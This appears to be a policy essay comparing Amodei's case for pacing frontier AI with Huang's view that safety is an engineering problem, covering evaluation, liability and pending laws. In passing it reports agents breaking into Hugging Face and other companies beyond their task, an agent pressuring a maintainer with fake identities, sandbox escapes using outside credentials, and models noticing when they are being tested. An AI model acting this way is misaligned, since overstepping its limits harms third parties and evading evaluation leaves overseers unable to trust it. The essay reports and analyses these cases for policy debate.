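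There is some evidence that businesses are held back in this way. In July 2025, before he was selling Claudeforce, Benioff said the main problem was that companies and workers were not ready for how quickly the technology was changing, rather than the technology itself, according to Axios' *Marc Benioff* (2025). If so, slower change might even help some of them. Sean Catlin of OSF Digital, a firm that installs Salesforce's products, described to Millward a workshop in which his team built a working prototype in one day, as part of a plan to cut the time a customer takes to sign up a new supplier from 38 days to 18. Catlin said the customer first has to "be comfortable with being uncomfortable". Both men sell help with this problem, so they have a reason to emphasise it.

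McKinsey's 37 percent figure is better evidence because it stayed flat while models improved so much, as METR's time horizons show. If value depended mainly on what models could do, more companies should have begun to see it in their profits. The survey could still have missed larger gains at companies that were already benefiting. Longer time horizons on software tasks may also be of little use to a company that mostly does other work.

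#### Models may not be reliable enough

Businesses may also use AI so little because it makes too many mistakes. If a model gets each step of a ten-step process right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the whole process correctly only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. A modest improvement in a model could therefore make a process reliable enough for most managers to automate.

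Salesforce has had this trouble with its own products. In October 2025 its head of AI told Fortune (2025) that the hard part was creating agents "that do things consistently" across a large business. *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined* (Holmes and McLaughlin) described a similar loss of confidence. The remark to Fortune predates this year's models. But in October 2026, OpenAI's agents still completed without help fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its researchers gave them, even though OpenAI has about as much expertise in using AI as any company could.

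This objection affects the 5 to 10 percent figure as well as the argument built on it. Suppose businesses obtain $10 of value and Amodei thinks $100 is possible. If $75 of that $100 would require more reliable models, only $25 is possible with today's models, and businesses already obtain 40 percent of it. If the value they obtain doubled every year, they would reach the $25 limit in about 1.3 years, well within the slowdown he wants. A low level of use could mean either that businesses are slow or that models are inadequate.

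Companies can also make AI more reliable without better models. One of Salesforce's tools lets a customer set fixed rules for the parts of a process that must always go the same way, and leave the rest to a language model. Engineers can add checks, connect better data and ask a person to approve risky steps. Pacing would allow all of this. It would also allow more reliable models, provided that companies could build them without making them much more capable in dangerous ways. That may be difficult, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes is also a better hacker.

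The two explanations are often hard to separate, even in a single case. PYMNTS's *Salesforce CEO Defends AI Ads as Standard Tech Marketing* describes a promotional video in which patients of a healthcare network book appointments through Agentforce. In reality, people still scheduled the appointments, because the network's compliance departments had delayed the system. The delay could be blamed on bureaucracy or on the model, since compliance staff check whether a system is reliable enough for patients, and a better model might have satisfied them sooner.

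#### Some benefits need better models

New medicines are the hardest case for Amodei's argument, because he expects so much of them. If today's models can't find the cures he hopes for, his estimate of potential value doesn't include those cures. Patients who die during an extra year of waiting can't benefit from a cure that comes later, whereas a business that hasn't learned to use Claude can still catch up.

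Amodei has explained why slowing AI could delay treatments by less time than it delays AI itself. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he said research, manufacturing and regulation all take time, and that the first COVID-19 vaccines took about a year and a half to distribute widely. If laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can test, a better model would mostly add to the drugs waiting to be tested, and slowing AI down would do patients little harm. But for a disease with no promising treatment, a year's delay in finding one could mean a year's delay in curing it. Faster drug approval, which Amodei also wants, would not remove that delay, because regulators could have approved the drug just as quickly without a slowdown.

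He could reasonably reply that avoiding a catastrophe may justify even large losses from waiting. But that is a different argument from the one he gave Salesforce's customers. It depends on the danger being serious, and by making it he would concede that the losses from waiting are large.

#### Companies want the best model

AI companies compete to have the best model. In a June 2026 interview summarised in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei called model quality the key to competition and said that Anthropic was "very far ahead". If customers had so little use for better models, they should care less about quality than about price or help with installation.

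Part of the answer is that customers can care about being ahead of one another. A law firm that has hardly begun to use its current model might still pay a great deal for a slightly better one because its rivals have it. The firm would fall behind if its supplier slowed down and its rivals' suppliers did not, but it would lose no ground if every developer slowed down together. The claim that customers lose little is therefore much more convincing for a coordinated slowdown than for one company acting alone.

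Customers also don't need the best model for everything. The Next Web reports that Benioff wants software that sends complex reasoning to Claude and simpler requests to smaller, cheaper models. Slower frontier development would barely affect the simpler requests. But the complex ones can still be valuable, since Salesforce expected to spend $300 million in a year on Anthropic's models.

### Whether organisations set the pace

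In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a more general reason to expect AI's benefits to arrive slowly. They take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

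The three researchers add a premise that Amodei's 5 to 10 percent figure doesn't establish by itself, which is that organisations set the pace at which businesses gain value from AI. If so, businesses will get much the same value over the next year or two whether frontier models improve quickly or slowly. The researchers also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Much ordinary business work is open-ended, such as deciding how to rescue a deal or whom to hire, so further gains in mathematics and programming may help most companies less than one would expect from benchmark scores.

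The same premise also supports an argument against Amodei. If AI's harms, like its benefits, appear only after organisations change, society has more time than he thinks and less need for a slowdown. This is plausible for harms that come from widespread use, such as large-scale job losses, because employers would have to reorganise their work first.

The argument is much less plausible for the danger that worries Amodei most. The agents attacked Hugging Face within days, and no hospital, bank or law firm had to adopt anything first. AI companies also adopt their own technology exceptionally fast, as OpenAI's heavy use of agents in its research shows. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. Capabilities could therefore rise quickly inside a few companies while most of the economy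 was still learning to use older models. A slowdown aimed at those companies would delay the danger more than it would delay most of the benefits.

Kapoor and colleagues mainly want institutions to reform, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience also depends on diffusion, because better security software can't protect a power company until the company installs it. Some of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed. If organisations like these adopt defences as slowly as they adopt everything else, an extra year or two could help them more than getting better models sooner.

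## Huang's argument that safety is an engineering problem

Huang sees no reason to make customers wait for better models, even if they would lose little by waiting. He thinks testing makes a product safe, not delay, so a company can be both fast and careful. He made this argument briefly at Dreamforce and defended it at length eight days later in a podcast interview with the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein.

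### From "people built it" to "run as fast as you can"

Huang starts from the point that people write AI's code, make its chips and give it its objective. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a detailed Chinese account of the interview, reports that he described an agent as software that plans its way towards an objective. He sees a group of agents as a form of distributed computing, which engineers have managed for decades. He was wary of words like "relentless" because, in his view, AI runs on electrical power and has no willpower.

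Huang argues that engineers know how to make such systems safe. They build a simulated environment, push the system until it fails, find the cause, redesign it and test it again. A company that still has doubts can hold the product back without anyone's permission. Its engineers can therefore work as fast as they like, since a failed test will stop a bad product before it reaches a customer. If every company does this, the whole industry can move at full speed.

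Nvidia's own business is the best evidence for this view. A chip company cannot fix a mistake in a processor after the factory has made it. In 1994 a fault in how the Pentium chip divided numbers cost Intel $475 million. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into verification, or checking that a design works, and 20 percent into design. Chips have still improved enormously. According to *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Huang also argues that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, and that alignment and evaluation are part of technical progress.

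Amodei could accept nearly all of this. Much of the work he wants companies to do with extra time, such as building better monitoring and sandboxes, is engineering. But classifying safety as an engineering problem doesn't establish how long the work will take, and Amodei claims that engineers won't have enough time at the present speed of development.

The comparison with chips is also incomplete. Someone verifying a processor knows the right answer to a division and can check the chip against it. Huang described alignment to Klein as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits, which would give AI engineers a similar specification. The attack on Hugging Face shows why that may not be enough. Some of the agents involved wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then joined it. Because they had already recognized the limit, a clearer list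 of forbidden methods might not have stopped them.

Huang's figures imply a slowdown. He told Klein that most AI labs put 80 percent of their effort into capabilities, and that he expects the balance to flip. If effort is proportional to computing power, a lab that made the switch overnight would cut the computing power it uses for capabilities to a quarter of its previous level. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, the lab would need 10 to 12 months to return to its previous level.

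Huang would presumably rather reach the new balance through growth, since he thinks the computing power used for evaluation could increase tenfold. If a lab uses 80 units for capabilities and 20 for evaluation, a tenfold increase would bring evaluation to 200 units. If that were 80 percent of the total, only 50 units would be left for capabilities. The lab would have to increase evaluation sixteenfold to keep 80 units for capabilities. Huang gave no date and was speaking in round numbers, but a lab that followed his advice quickly would be pacing in something close to Amodei's sense.

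### One company's doubts and the whole industry's speed

Huang accepts that a company should slow down when it has doubts about its own work, but he rejects the idea that other companies should slow down with it. At the All-In Summit, he described pausing and pacing as voluntary measures for a company that feels out of control, according to 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录，揭秘 AI 时代的权力图谱与生存法则* (2026), which prints a rough translation of the conversation.

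There is a good case for requiring only the company with the faulty product to stop. That company knows the most about the fault and can fix it soonest. Making its competitors stop too would penalize careful companies for a careless one's mistake and deprive customers of products that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

Klein raised the usual objection, that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. More than 1,300 employees of AI labs had by then signed the open letter on pacing, which makes the same argument. Huang rejected this argument. "These are companies with agency," he said, as quoted in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026). He told Klein that nobody was forcing the labs to launch untested products.

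He is right that competition doesn't excuse an unsafe launch. But even if every company follows his rule honestly, the one that goes ahead will tend to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Suppose five companies each have a dangerous model, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. Companies that use the same tests would tend to make the same mistakes, which would lower that figure but make it more likely that all five misjudge their models. A common standard would help by subjecting the most optimistic company to someone else's judgement.

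Three days after Dreamforce, Huang told CBS News that the industry should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else", as quoted by Shilov (2026) in *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, calls this the opposite of his earlier advice to pause when out of control. The two are compatible, though, if each company goes at full speed until it has doubts of its own and then stops. Acting "irrespective of anyone else" even makes the duty to stop stricter, since a company with doubts could not wait for its rivals to stop first. Altman had made much the same point at Dreamforce.

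### Huang and Amodei since 2025

Huang was arguing with Amodei over safety long before Dreamforce. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2025, he told reporters that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, Fortune reported. According to Huang, Amodei thought AI was so frightening and so expensive that only Anthropic should build it. Huang said that people who want to develop AI safely should do it in the open, not in a dark room. That summer, on the Big Technology podcast, Amodei called Huang's account an outrageous lie and denied ever saying that only Anthropic should build AI.

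The two men were then arguing mainly about who should build AI. Huang relied on outside scrutiny as the safeguard in Paris, but on the developer's own confidence at Dreamforce. He hasn't entirely dropped the idea of outside scrutiny. At All-In and again with Klein, he supported independent evaluators, comparing them to financial auditors. This is close to the first step of Amodei's plan.

By 2026 Huang was also attacking the forecasts behind the calls for caution. In July he told Axios (*Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026) that talk of the end of humanity was "complete nonsense" and that scaring people away from using AI was the greater danger. When asked about Amodei's essay at All-In, he said companies must take its passages on safety very seriously. He praised the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, for speaking up,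 but said the predictions had no scientific basis.

Huang then listed predictions that he considers false. One was that AI would replace radiologists within five years, which did not happen. Another was that AI would soon write 90 percent of code, which resembles a forecast Amodei made in March 2025. Amodei was too early, but by May 2026 Claude was writing 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, so this is a poor example of groundless alarm. A third was that AI would eliminate half of entry-level jobs within months. Amodei's version, from May 2025, allowed one to five years, and most of that time remains.

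Huang told CBS News that there was a zero percent chance of AI ending the world by 2030. When Klein cited the estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, of a 10 percent chance that AI destroys society, Huang called it irresponsible and said that no research supported it. He also dismissed such fears as a "distraction", according to Ruberry (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*. Nobody can reliably calculate either Hinton's number or Huang's. But the engineering argument doesn't require the risk to be zero. Aircraft engineers accept that crashes are possible and take their probability into account when they design planes.

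### Where withholding a product does not help

#### Harm during testing

Klein pointed out that OpenAI had not released the system that attacked Hugging Face, so holding back a product would not have helped.

Huang answered that the safeguard belongs in the laboratory. The company should find the root cause, fix it, change its procedures, and keep systems away from the outside world until they are ready. If a lab said that it could not contain its experiments, Huang said, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down", which goes further than anything Amodei has asked for. Huang guaranteed that Nvidia would close if it ever lost control in that way.

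But the condition is extreme. OpenAI did not believe that containment was impossible, since it had tested its isolated environment before the attack. After every escape, a lab in that position can truthfully say that it understands the problem and is working on it, so it never reaches the point at which Huang would close it. He also didn't say how to recognise that point or who he meant by "we".

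#### Models that stay inside the company

Amodei worries about developers using unreleased models to build better ones, but Huang finds little new in this. He told Klein that recursive self-improvement is how computing has always worked, because engineers use software to design computers, which run better software, which helps design the next ones. He acknowledged that the cycle is getting faster. His safeguard is a release process, because businesses won't accept software that keeps changing while they use it.

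Customers can insist on stable software only when they are the users. A company's own researchers may welcome a model that improves every week. Huang's principle could cover internal use if a company treated it as a release and required the same tests before its staff could use a new model. Huang suggested something similar when he said, according to 华尔街见闻, that Nvidia would never give its computing power to a system whose evaluation left people out. But he has not proposed a general rule, and Amodei's waiting period for internal research is much closer to one.

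#### Models that nobody can recall

Huang enthusiastically supports open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He thinks companies need them to adapt AI to their own work and control their own infrastructure. Nvidia now owns Hugging Face, where developers publish many of these models.

The developer of a closed model can withhold it before launch, and if users find a serious fault afterwards, can switch it off or add a filter. The developer of an open-weight model can only withhold it before release, because people who have downloaded it can keep running the faulty version and can train its safeguards away. By Huang's own standard, then, a developer should be far more confident in a model before publishing its parameters than before offering it as a paid service.

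Openness also has advantages for safety. Outsiders can study the parameters directly and may find faults that the developer missed. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model to investigate the attack. These are good reasons to publish many models, but they don't make an irreversible mistake easier to correct.

#### People who are not customers

Hugging Face had not bought the agents that broke into its servers, and neither had the open-source maintainer whom an agent pressured using fake identities in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. Such victims can't stop paying for the product, as an unhappy customer can, and the actual customers may be satisfied with it. Huang relies on liability, which is a legal tool rather than an engineering one, to make a company care about these people. Liability may give the company a strong reason to prevent harm, but it can't help the company recognise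 a danger that its tests have missed.

### When the model suspects a test

Every version of Huang's argument depends on tests that show how a system will behave in real use. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

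Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it matters because a model that behaves well when it identifies a situation as a test may behave differently when it doesn't. Volkswagen created the same problem deliberately. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that the company had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and turn their pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The cars had passed every laboratory test, and outside researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

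A rough calculation shows how much evidence evaluators could lose when a model suspects it is being tested. If 1,000 independent test runs produce no violation, evaluators can be 95 percent confident that the true violation rate is below about 0.3 percent. If the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't, and the upper limit on its violation rate in that case rises to about 7 percent. To show with the same confidence that this rate is below one in 10,000, evaluators would need about 750,000 runs without a violation instead of 30,000, assuming the model suspected a test equally often.

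That is close to the worst case. A model that considers that it might be in a test may dismiss the idea, or behave the same way regardless. It may also suspect tests just as often in real use, in which case the test results would apply there too. Suspicion can even make behaviour worse, as when Claude broke into real companies' systems partly because it mistook them for a simulation. So evaluators can't correct for suspicion just by assuming that every test makes the model look better than it is.

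This uncertainty especially affects favorable test results. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's training may have made the model much safer, but the model may also have become better at noticing when it was being watched. The percentages alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

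Engineers are also working on this problem. They can make test scenarios from records of real use, or monitor models after release and compare the results. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it misbehaved somewhat more often. Huang could fairly cite such work in support of his argument. Until it succeeds, however, a company that follows his advice exactly and tests its product can still be wrongly confident in the results.

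### How cars and aircraft became safer

Huang's favourite comparison is with other products. He told Klein that an AI company has the same ability and duty as a carmaker to hold back something unsafe. Cars and airliners are good examples for him because both became far safer while their makers kept improving them. American road deaths fell from about 5.5 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of dying had fallen from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22.

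Engineers invented nearly all the equipment responsible. Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer, designed the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, years before American law required belts in new cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that these belts cut the risk of death for people in the front seats of a car by about 45 percent.

But seat belts protect only the people who wear them. In the early 1980s, only about 14 percent of Americans in front seats did, so belts prevented roughly 6 percent of the front-seat deaths that would otherwise have occurred (0.45 × 0.14). States began requiring people to wear belts in 1984, and about 90 percent now do. At that rate, belts prevent about 40 percent of those deaths. Changing habits and better belt design contributed, but most of the benefit came after governments had required first that cars have belts and then that people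 wear them.

Outside bodies also judge whether these products are safe, which Huang's comparison leaves out.

| | New cars in the United States | Airliners | AI models under Huang's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the product is safe to sell | The manufacturer, against federal standards | A government regulator, which certifies the design | The developer |
| Who can order it out of use | NHTSA, through a recall | The regulator, by grounding the fleet | No specialised body |
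| Who investigates failures | The manufacturer and government investigators | Independent government investigators | The developer, perhaps with outside auditors |

Aviation shows that engineers can be confident in a design and still be wrong about its safety. Before the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952, its maker repeatedly pressurised a section of cabin to see how long the metal would last. De Havilland had already subjected that section to a much higher pressure, which happened to strengthen it against fatigue, so the test made the cabin look far more durable than it was. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954. The British authorities withdrew the aircraft's certificate, government scientists found the cause by testing a whole fuselage in a water tank, and other manufacturers used the findings in their own jets.

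Boeing was also confident in its 737 MAX, even after the first of the two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Regulators grounded the plane after the second. Outside certification had failed too, because the US regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Embedded evaluators could fail in the same way if they depended on the companies they inspected.

Aviation history supports Huang in that governments did not make every manufacturer slow down when one company's aircraft crashed, and investigators' findings still reached the whole industry. It supports Amodei on common standards and outside inspection. Certifying a new airliner design also typically takes at least five years, and the manufacturer can't shorten the wait because it feels confident.

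Neither comparison shows how fast AI should advance. A new airliner does not help design its successor within weeks, and a crash kills a limited number of people, so engineers could learn from accidents one at a time. Amodei fears that a single AI accident could do too much damage for anyone to rely on learning that way.

### What speed could do for safety

Faster progress can also produce better defences. CBS News reports in *Nvidia says its new OpenShell platform can stop AI agents* (2026) that more than 100 organisations use OpenShell, Nvidia's platform for controlling AI agents, and that Nvidia says the platform could have stopped the Hugging Face attack. Nvidia has an obvious interest in that claim, and the attackers had already escaped one environment that OpenAI considered secure. But the general point is sound, because Hugging Face finished its investigation in hours with AI's help,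 and METR relied on a model to read transcripts that were too long for its staff.

Better models help attackers as well, so the benefit depends on who gets the models first and how quickly they can use them. A software company can run a new model on its own code in an afternoon, while a hospital with old equipment may take years to install the repairs. Giving trusted defenders early access to a new model would improve their chances, and a company could do that while still withholding the model from everyone else.

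More capable models could also write more realistic tests and catch faults that people overlook. METR's tests in November suggest that models cannot yet give this help with some of the hardest work. If they could do so soon, a slowdown before then would delay that help, which is a reason to time a slowdown carefully and perhaps begin it later than Amodei wants.

Another strong reply from Huang's side is that real use exposes some faults that laboratory testing misses, because developers can't imagine everything that millions of people will ask a model to do. Tests can also overstate or understate risk. OpenAI's model was far less likely to break into infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's normal setup, so a company that studied only the stripped-down version would have overestimated the risk to ordinary users.

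This is a better argument against long delays in releasing models than against pacing. It is also in tension with Huang's own advice, since a company that waits until it is sure can't learn from its users while it waits. Releasing a model in stages, first to a few closely monitored customers and then more widely, would meet both concerns. Under pacing, companies would still release models and people would still find their faults. If a new generation arrived every six months instead of every three, users would have twice as long to find the faults in one before its developer built the next.

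## Huang's claim that no new laws are needed

Huang thinks AI needs no new laws, although laws did much to make cars and aircraft safer. He said at Dreamforce that "the market forces are already there". Customers abandon products that fail them, so a company that sells unsafe AI should lose business. Where customers can't discipline a company, he relies on liability law, which already lets injured people sue. If both work, a new law would add cost and delay without making anyone safer.

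Market pressure does have some effect. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models after the Hugging Face attack, though no law required it to. But customers can react only to failures they hear about, and two of the organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that regulation helps determine what markets reward. He calls the present race for customers and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". A law that made companies disclose security incidents would strengthen the market pressure Huang relies on.

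### Trump's phone call and the politics of regulation

The day before Dreamforce, Trump phoned Huang on stage at the All-In Summit, and Huang put him on speakerphone. Trump called the growing concern about AI a "hoax" and said that a slowdown would only benefit China, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). TechCrunch reported that Huang told Trump they would not let a slowdown happen.

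Congress was already discussing a law. On the day of the call, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. Their draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. But on the day of the keynote, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that agreement was a long way off.

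Benioff told ABC7 San Francisco that regulations around the models already existed, but he gave no examples. His view that AI companies must be accountable also depends on existing law, since he expects those that fail to regulate themselves to be sued.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law would still have to survive Trump's veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, favours light rules that address the main concerns, while Huang wants none.

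Trump opposes regulation, but his administration is still involved in AI companies' decisions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposal to require government approval before each release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. Without a statute, companies may therefore still need official permission, but without the published criteria and right of appeal that a good statute would give them.

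### Why liability acts after harm

Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay when a defective product injures someone. In most American states, the victim generally doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings caused the injury. Courts haven't settled whether AI software counts as a product, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. A victim can also sue for negligence, which requires showing that the company failed to take reasonable care.

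Huang could put more emphasis on one advantage of this kind of law, its flexibility. "Reasonable care" is a general standard, so it applies to dangers that no legislator foresaw. It also lets engineers choose how to meet it.

But a court usually can't award damages until someone has been harmed. The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful beforehand, but only in proportion to what the company could lose. Suppose an accident would do $500 billion of damage, roughly the scale Amodei fears, and has a 1 percent chance of happening this year. The expected damage is $5 billion. If the company would go bankrupt after paying $200 billion, its expected liability is only $2 billion. The threat of lawsuits would then justify only two-fifths of the prevention spending that the danger justifies.

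Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. In a passage of his November essay that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that liability is not enough on its own and that a company shouldn't escape lawsuits merely by complying with new safety rules. Mowshowitz agrees, because he thinks liability alone gives companies the wrong incentives.

### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

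SB 53 makes a company follow its own framework, but it doesn't set a minimum standard of safety or let California block a model or limit the speed of development. If a company promised in its framework to stop training under certain conditions, ignoring the promise would break the law. The company could still rewrite the framework, provided it published the change and its reasons.

Amodei noted in June that New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect how other governments in the US and abroad handle AI.

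The European Union's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also make them restrict a model's sale in Europe or withdraw it.

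Losing the European market would be a good reason for a company to slow down and fix a model. But the Commission cannot limit how quickly an American company improves models in its own laboratory, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Like Huang's rule, the Act mostly controls what companies sell.

### An agent that damages a stranger's servers

Suppose a large AI company in California tests an unreleased agent. The company has left its monitors off, as OpenAI did in July. The agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a small hosting company. Nobody gets hurt, but the hosting company spends $3 million on repairs and loses some customer data.

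| Existing rule | How it would apply | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | Poorly, because the company has not sold the agent to anyone | Probably no claim |
| Negligence | The hosting company argues that testing without monitors was careless | Perhaps $3 million in damages, after a lawsuit |
| SB 53 | The harm falls far below the law's definition of a catastrophe | Perhaps no duty to report, but a penalty if the company broke its own framework |
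| EU AI Act | The exemption for research probably covers an unreleased model | Probably nothing, unless the agent ran on a model already sold in Europe |

Negligence is the hosting company's strongest claim, but it could still fail. Many American courts refuse to award damages for purely financial losses, so the case might depend on whether lost data counts as damaged property. American law also lets victims sue hackers, but the victim has to show that the access was intentional, and the AI company never intended its agent to break in.

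SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has a narrower reporting duty than its title suggests. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A company must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could dispute whether the escape in this example qualifies.

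None of these rules would make the AI company stop training while it looked for the cause. It might stop anyway, as OpenAI did and as Huang expects a responsible company to do. If it didn't, the hosting company's lawsuit could take years, and the AI company would have replaced the model several times by then.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, outlines a law based on five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. In *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Parekh (2026) explains how each would work and reports that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

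A company would have to assess the dangers each time it started training a frontier model or using one internally, much earlier than under a rule about releases. Constantin (2026) also reports this requirement in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company would have to disclose serious incidents too. In the hosting example, the AI company would have had to consider what its agent might do before using it.

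Testing and auditing would let someone else check that assessment. A government agency or government-licensed private organisations would test each model, backed by the power to block its release or internal training. This is the main difference from SB 53, which lets a company publish a poor assessment and carry on.

Embedded evaluators would watch the work between formal tests. In the hosting example, an evaluator could have noticed that the monitors were off and told the regulator, which could then have blocked further training.

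Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

A waiting period slows the loop by making researchers use older tools. If a company finishes a significantly better model every 90 days and has to wait 90 days before using each one, its researchers are always one generation behind. If it finished models faster, they would be more generations behind, so the limit becomes stricter as development accelerates.

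The word "significantly" could create a loophole. A company might make ten upgrades of 5 percent each, none of which looks significant, and end up with a model 63 percent better (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Regulators would have to measure improvement from the last model that completed its wait, not from the last upgrade.

The final principle, pacing, would block models above certain capability thresholds until their safety and security caught up. Unlike a waiting period, which ends on a fixed date even if the company has learned nothing, the block would last until the safety work was good enough. It therefore needs an agreed test of safety, which does not yet exist.

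### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable political change.

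| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards before internal or external use |
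| Direct limit on the pace of development | No | No | Yes |

The original FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte in July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's new version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not signed on to it, but the two are still negotiating.

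FRONTIER is the least likely of the three to slow development. Companies would spend some time on evaluations, and the government could stop a dangerous model, but the bill would not hold back a company whose models passed.

The MONITOR Act could delay releases considerably, because a company would need approval for each advanced model. It would slow development mainly by delaying income from new models, though a rich company could train its next model while it waited. Huang would object to the licence, but its effect would be close to that of his own advice not to release a product before it is safe, except that a regulator, rather than the company, would have to be confident that it is safe.

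Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government directly limit the pace of AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make companies keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit inputs such as computing power. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues say this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Because the bill covers internal use, a company could not avoid it by keeping its best model off the market.

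The bill would also help the hosting company in the example by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would remove much of the doubt about whether the company could recover its $3 million. The bill would add civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the sponsors' outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs' stated reason, that "No industry gets to police itself," directly contradicts Huang.

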